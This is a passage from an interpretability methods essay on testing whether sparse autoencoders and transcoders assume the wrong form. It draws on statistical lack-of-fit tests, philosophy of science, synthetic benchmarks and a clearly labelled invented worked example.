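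They also made the same change to the activations of their 18-layer model and of its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the differences grew in later layers. The largest dictionaries had the lowest reconstruction error but scored slightly worse on this test, so lower error did not bring a closer match in mechanism. But per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores, which is evidence that cross-layer ones are not much less faithful overall.

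### Does a hidden shortcut matter?

In an online discussion of the study, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. Lange, one of the study's researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should pass such a test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness, because two networks might multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

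The toy network can illustrate this reply. Consider four one-step units, one for each choice of signs in

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

The sum of the four units equals i for every input between −1 and +1, so testing values such as 0.7 would not distinguish them from the network. Larger inputs do. At a = 4, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives i = 3, while the four units sum to 4. Setting e to zero also reveals the difference, and does so on one of the original 16 inputs.

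Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters if a single layer could do the whole task anyway. Lange answered that a cross-layer transcoder is meant to show how the network solved the task, and this network used two steps. That seems right for anyone who wants to monitor or edit the intermediate step. Someone who only needs to predict outputs could use the lookup table, at least on familiar inputs.

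The same reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange replied that the loss encourages such omissions, and that the team was working on more cases. Until those cases are available, the objection has some force, because a single prompt can't show how common the problem is.

The study's most promising remedy is to penalise each decoder direction separately, so that sixteen directions incur the same penalty as sixteen latents. A reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

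### When a richer form shows no plateau

These cases limit what we can conclude when one form's error plateaus and a richer form's keeps falling. The richer form may be improving because it memorises more as it grows, much as an overly powerful probe can learn a task by itself. If rank-1 units level off at an error of 0.20 and a more flexible form reaches 0.05, the flexible form fits the outputs better, but the network may not compute them that way either.

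Testing on new inputs helps only if they differ from the training data in a way that exposes the wrong mechanism. In Olah's example, a random held-out sample would contain p as often as the training data did, so the memorising latent would do just as well on it. Inputs that resemble p without being equal to it, such as (0.8, 0.8, 0, ...), are much more likely to reveal the memorisation.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a failure in transcoders by changing only where their inputs came from. The transcoders replaced all four MLPs of a small language model and were trained to preserve its predictions. During training, some received the original network's activations, and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A perfect copy of each MLP would do well in both settings.

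| Training input | Increase in prediction loss, same kind of input | Increase in prediction loss, other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

The second group had apparently learned to compensate for the specific errors of the transcoders before them. By contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues split the network's weights into rank-1 pieces, and these raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. The best transcoders raised it by less on the input they were trained for, so choosing the method with the lowest error would have meant choosing the more brittle one.

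Interventions can reveal shortcuts that testing on new inputs does not. In the imaginary decomposition with separate weights for every text, switching on the weights for other texts would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train their pieces so that switching any combination of the supposedly unimportant ones on or off has little effect. This succeeded only partly. A 20-step search for the most damaging combination found one with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original network, and a 320-step search found one with a divergence of 40.

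Interventions on the original network are especially useful because the replacement doesn't determine the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a replacement with the wrong mechanism will tend to predict effects that don't appear. If a richer form loses its advantage under such tests, it is not the right replacement for the simpler form, though the plateau may still be evidence that the simpler form is misspecified.

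## How to test whether the assumed form is wrong

To show that a form is wrong, researchers need to know how much error would remain if the form were right. For simple data, statisticians work this out with a standard method called the lack-of-fit test.

### The lack-of-fit test

*The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates*, a page from a Penn State statistics course, uses a straight line to predict how many new accounts a bank opens from the minimum deposit it requires. The data are 11 observations at six deposit sizes, and the squared errors around the line add up to 14,742. Of this total, 1,148 is pure error, which comes from differences between observations with the same deposit. No curve could predict those differences from the deposit alone. The other 13,594 is lack of fit, which comes from the gaps between the line and the average number of new accounts at each deposit size.

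Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent comparisons behind it) gives

lack of fit: 13,594 / 4 ≈ 3,398

pure error: 1,148 / 5 ≈ 230

If the true relationship were a straight line, both numbers would estimate the same noise and their ratio would usually be close to 1. Here it is 14.8, and a ratio that large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

This test doesn't work for a network layer, which always gives the same output for the same complete input. Pure error is then zero, so the ratio is infinite for any fitted model that isn't perfect. The test would reject even a transcoder with exactly the right form if its training was slightly imperfect. A better comparison is with the error that remains after the same training on artificial data that has the assumed form. Repeating the run with different random seeds isn't enough, because runs that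 all stop too early can reach the same wrong value.

The classical test still works when the fitted model receives only part of the input. For the single-position models of first-layer attention discussed earlier, occurrences of the same token in different contexts are the repeated inputs, like the repeated deposit sizes, and the variation in attention output among them is pure error.

### What a plateau can refute

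The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction counts against the whole group of assumptions behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his conclusion that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". A prediction that a transcoder's error will fall below 0.05 depends on the assumed form being right and on the transcoder having enough latents, training and input. A plateau above 0.05 shows only that at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

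Astronomers faced the same problem when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Duhem's followers that some responses to a failed prediction are more reasonable than others, even if all are logically possible. When error plateaus, researchers can often find out which response is reasonable by testing the other assumptions separately, for example by training for longer.

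According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim probably would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Suppose training problems cause the error of 40% of transcoders to plateau even when their assumed form is right. The claim that the form is wrong would then pass a test based only on the plateau 40% of the time when the form is right.

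### A seven-step procedure

A harder test could have seven steps:

1. Before training, write down the form, a rival form and the error curve that each predicts.
2. Train at four or more widths with L0 fixed, using several seeds and tuning the learning rate at each width. Fit curves with and without a floor.
3. Train the same model on artificial data that obeys the form. If it stalls there too, the training is at fault.
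4. Train it on artificial data that breaks the form in a known way, and check that the predicted plateau appears.
5. Find out whether the input predicts the residual, and what kind of function is needed.
6. Compare the rival at equal parameters, L0 and compute.
7. Test both forms on new inputs and under interventions.

Writing down predictions beforehand makes it harder to choose an explanation after seeing the curve. Nested hypotheses, like those Zaher and colleagues compared across layers, can make the alternatives explicit. But Rubin (2025) argues that preregistering a plan doesn't make a test's severity easier to judge if researchers may depart from the plan, because nobody knows how often they would do so if the study were repeated. Running the whole procedure, including any changes to the plan, on artificial data that obeys the assumed form partly addresses this problem by showing how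 often the procedure would reject a correct form.

At least four widths are needed because a power law with a floor can pass exactly through three points. Several seeds are needed because chance differences between runs can be large. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four similar SAE designs with three seeds each. On many common quality scores, a different design scored best with each seed. Reconstruction error distinguished the designs more reliably, so it is a good measure for a width sweep, although it can't show that the latents are right.

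Chanin also gives a rule for when the difference between two single scores is reliable. It should be at least 3.93 times the standard deviation of five repeats. If that standard deviation is 0.002, a difference of less than 0.008 between two errors could easily be noise.

### Testbeds with known features

An SAE can stall on artificial data even when its assumed form is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built each 100-dimensional activation by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct width and L0, and three of them left about a third of the variance unexplained. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while an SAE that kept the 20 largest latents on each input found 99.9% of them. A team that had trained only BatchTopK SAEs might have wrongly concluded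 that the features were not directions.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the best found 43% of the directions and the others found only 7% to 9%.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAEs detected individual features with an average F1 score of 0.88 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms), compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the true labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, not the assumption that features are directions. This is true of their dataset, which was built to satisfy the assumption, but in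 a language model both could be at fault. Their SAEs also had only 4,096 latents, chosen to imitate real conditions, so the result mixes a shortage of latents with training problems. To separate the two, step 3 needs SAEs wide enough to make an exact copy possible.

The network in *Sparse Transformer*, released in October 2026, is a more natural testbed because it learned its features from text. Each MLP output is a sum of eight vectors from a known set of 8,192. The study trained transcoders and SAEs with 8,192 latents in several ways, using three seeds for each. The table gives their average normalised errors.

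| Active latents | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 |
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 |
| 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 |
| 8 on average (BatchTopK) | 0.0099 | 0.0451 |
| 8, trained as nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 0.0361 | 0.0528 |

The transcoder with eight active latents is an example of step 3. Its form matches the layer exactly, so its error of 0.0094 comes from training. The transcoder with four active latents comes close to step 4, because it can't reproduce a sum of eight separate vectors. Its error is 2.5 times as high, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. To complete step 4, the team would also need to predict that error in advance, for example by keeping only the four largest known contributions on each input and measuring the resulting error.

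The table also shows that error alone is a poor guide to form. The transcoder with 16 active latents no longer matches the layer's form exactly, but it has the lowest error. Matryoshka training, which mainly changes the training objective, raised the error by more than halving the number of active latents did. The error from step 3 is therefore a fair standard of comparison only for models trained in the same way.

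The study did not measure a plateau because it kept the number of latents fixed. But it released 35 versions of the network, including some with 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons per layer. If we trained transcoders with eight active latents on these versions, the error should level off at a higher value in versions with more active neurons. For circuits, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers for testing circuit-finding methods. We could also use it to measure how often the formal circuit tests described earlier give wrong results.

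### What the residual can reveal

Statisticians often test a model's form by trying to predict the model's errors. *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models* (2015) fits a flexible regression to the residuals of a linear model. If the linear model is right, the residuals contain only noise, so the regression shouldn't predict them well. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) trains this regression on separate data, so it can't succeed by memorising noise.

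For a noise-free target, the residual is a fixed function of the complete input, so a sufficiently flexible model could predict it even if the assumed form were right and the error came only from training. For example, if an SAE makes every reconstruction 10% too short, the residual is 0.1x, where x is the input, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that this kind of shrinkage was not the main reason its linear maps could predict SAE errors. Researchers should therefore check which simple functions predict the residual, and whether the same functions also predict the residual from step 3.

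A negative result rules out only the problems that the chosen regression could detect. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) compared two tests on simulated data in which the model omitted a quadratic effect of one of 100 variables. A residual-prediction test detected the omission in 71% of datasets, and in all of them when the effect was stronger. A test that grouped cases by their predicted values detected it in only 5.5% to 9%, slightly above the 5% false-alarm rate that such tests allow.

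### Fair comparisons with a rival

A hypothesis can fit the data better than its rival and still be wrong. In an example Mayo discusses, seeing one white swan rules out the claim that all swans are black. The sighting therefore strongly favours the claim that 90% of swans are white over the claim that all are black, but it is hardly evidence that the proportion is 90% rather than 30%.

The comparison is most useful if only the assumed form changes. *DifFRACT* similarly varied only the training task. It trained transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures and settings on three blocks of an image generator. At equal L0, the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or slightly better in all six comparisons.

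Researchers can also compare an interpretability model with a version whose ability to learn is severely restricted. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than fully trained ones. If such a baseline levels off at nearly the same error, the plateau depends little on the directions that the SAE learned. But the baseline isn't fully random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting direction.

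Comparisons based on other scores also require testing those scores. Chanin tested common measures on a perfect SAE, built from the true features of an artificial dataset, and on SAEs with random or shuffled weights. He also found that SAEs could score worse on two popular measures the longer they trained.

### An invented example

Suppose a layer's output depends on the current token and the previous one. A team fits a transcoder whose latents each read only one of these positions. In the rival transcoder, each latent reads both. The numbers in this example are invented.

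**Step 1.** The team suspects that the layer's outputs have the form

y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.7x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are readings at the two positions. They are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, so the three terms contribute variances of 1, 1 and 0.49. For any fixed x₁, the product averages zero, so no function of x₁ alone helps predict it, and the same holds for x₂. The one-position transcoder's error should therefore level off at 0.49/2.49, or about 0.20, however wide it is. Without the product, it should fall close to zero.

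**Step 2.** With 50 active latents, the average errors over five seeds at 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents are 0.300, 0.240, 0.216 and 0.206. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.002. A power law without a floor misses these values by up to 0.014, while one with a floor of 0.20 fits them to within 0.001. At 4 million latents, the curve without a floor predicts an error of 0.175 and the curve with a floor predicts 0.203. The team trains a transcoder of this width and measures 0.203. Doubling the training time at 1 million latents lowers the error by only 0.001.

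**Steps 3 and 4.** The team keeps the real inputs but replaces the outputs with x₁ + x₂, which has the assumed form. The error falls to 0.01 at 1 million latents. When the team adds the product back, the expected error is 0.197 from the product plus 1% of the remaining variance, or 0.205 in total. The transcoder's error levels off at that total.

In step 5, a linear map from both positions predicts 1% of the residual's variance on new data, while products of readings from the two positions predict 92%. Adding a third position doesn't help.

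**Step 6.** Each of the rival's latents stores three vectors instead of two, so the team gives the rival two-thirds as many latents to keep the total number of stored vectors equal. At the same L0 and training compute, the rival's error is 0.03. The one-position transcoder's error is still 0.203 when it has 75 active latents, so that both models use 150 vectors per input.

**Step 7.** On computer code, which was absent from the training data, the rival's error is 0.04 and the one-position transcoder's is 0.22. The team then changes the readings directly. Raising either x₁ or x₂ from 1 to 2 raises y from 2.7 to 4.4, and raising both gives 6.8. A one-position transcoder of any width must add the separate effects, so if it gets the two single changes right, it will predict 2.7 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 6.1 for both together. The rival predicts 6.7, which is closer to the actual 6.8.

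| Check | Invented result, which supports a wrong form | Different result and the cause it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wider transcoder | Error stays near 0.20 | Error falls to 0.175: too few latents so far |
| Longer training | Almost no change | Error falls clearly: too little training |
| Data that obeys the form | Error falls to 0.01 | Error stalls near 0.20: poor training |
| Data that breaks the form | Error levels off at 0.205, as predicted | Error falls close to zero: this break doesn't explain the plateau |
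| Residual | Products across positions predict it | Another position predicts it: missing input. No simple function predicts it: perhaps incompressible structure |
| Rival at equal budget | Much lower error | Lower error only with more active parameters: extra capacity |
| New inputs and interventions | Rival keeps its advantage | Rival loses its advantage: it may have memorised the training data |

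Together, these results would be strong evidence against the one-position form. They would be weaker evidence for the rival form, because latents that read both positions could approximate the product without computing it the way the network does.

### Objections

The procedure takes a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE with 74,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Trying three learning rates with five seeds at each of four widths would take 60 runs, or about 720 GPU-hours at that rate, and wider models need more. Tuning the learning rate with one seed, then adding four seeds at the best rate, would reduce this to 28 runs and about 340 GPU-hours. Small artificial datasets require much less compute. An SAE trains on the standard SynthSAEBench data in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

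Artificial data may also be too easy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" and that nobody knows how many features to simulate or how strongly they should be correlated. A model that trains well on artificial data may still train badly on real activations, so passing step 3 doesn't completely rule out a training problem. Results can also differ in size between settings. The transcoder had about a quarter of the SAE's error in *Sparse Transformer*, but only a modest advantage at best in *DifFRACT*. For transcoders, keeping the real inputs and changing only the outputs, as in the invented example, makes the test less artificial. This doesn't work for SAEs, because their input is also their target.

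The right form may be one that nobody has proposed. John Stuart Mill warned that besides two hypotheses that fit the facts, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible". Duhem argued that refuting the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else. This objection limits what we can conclude about the rival from steps 6 and 7. It weakens the case against the original form less, because that case can rely mainly on the width sweep and the artificial data. To look for structure that the rival also misses, researchers can train a wide dense MLP on the rival's residual, repeat the test on artificial data that obeys the rival's form, and compare the results.
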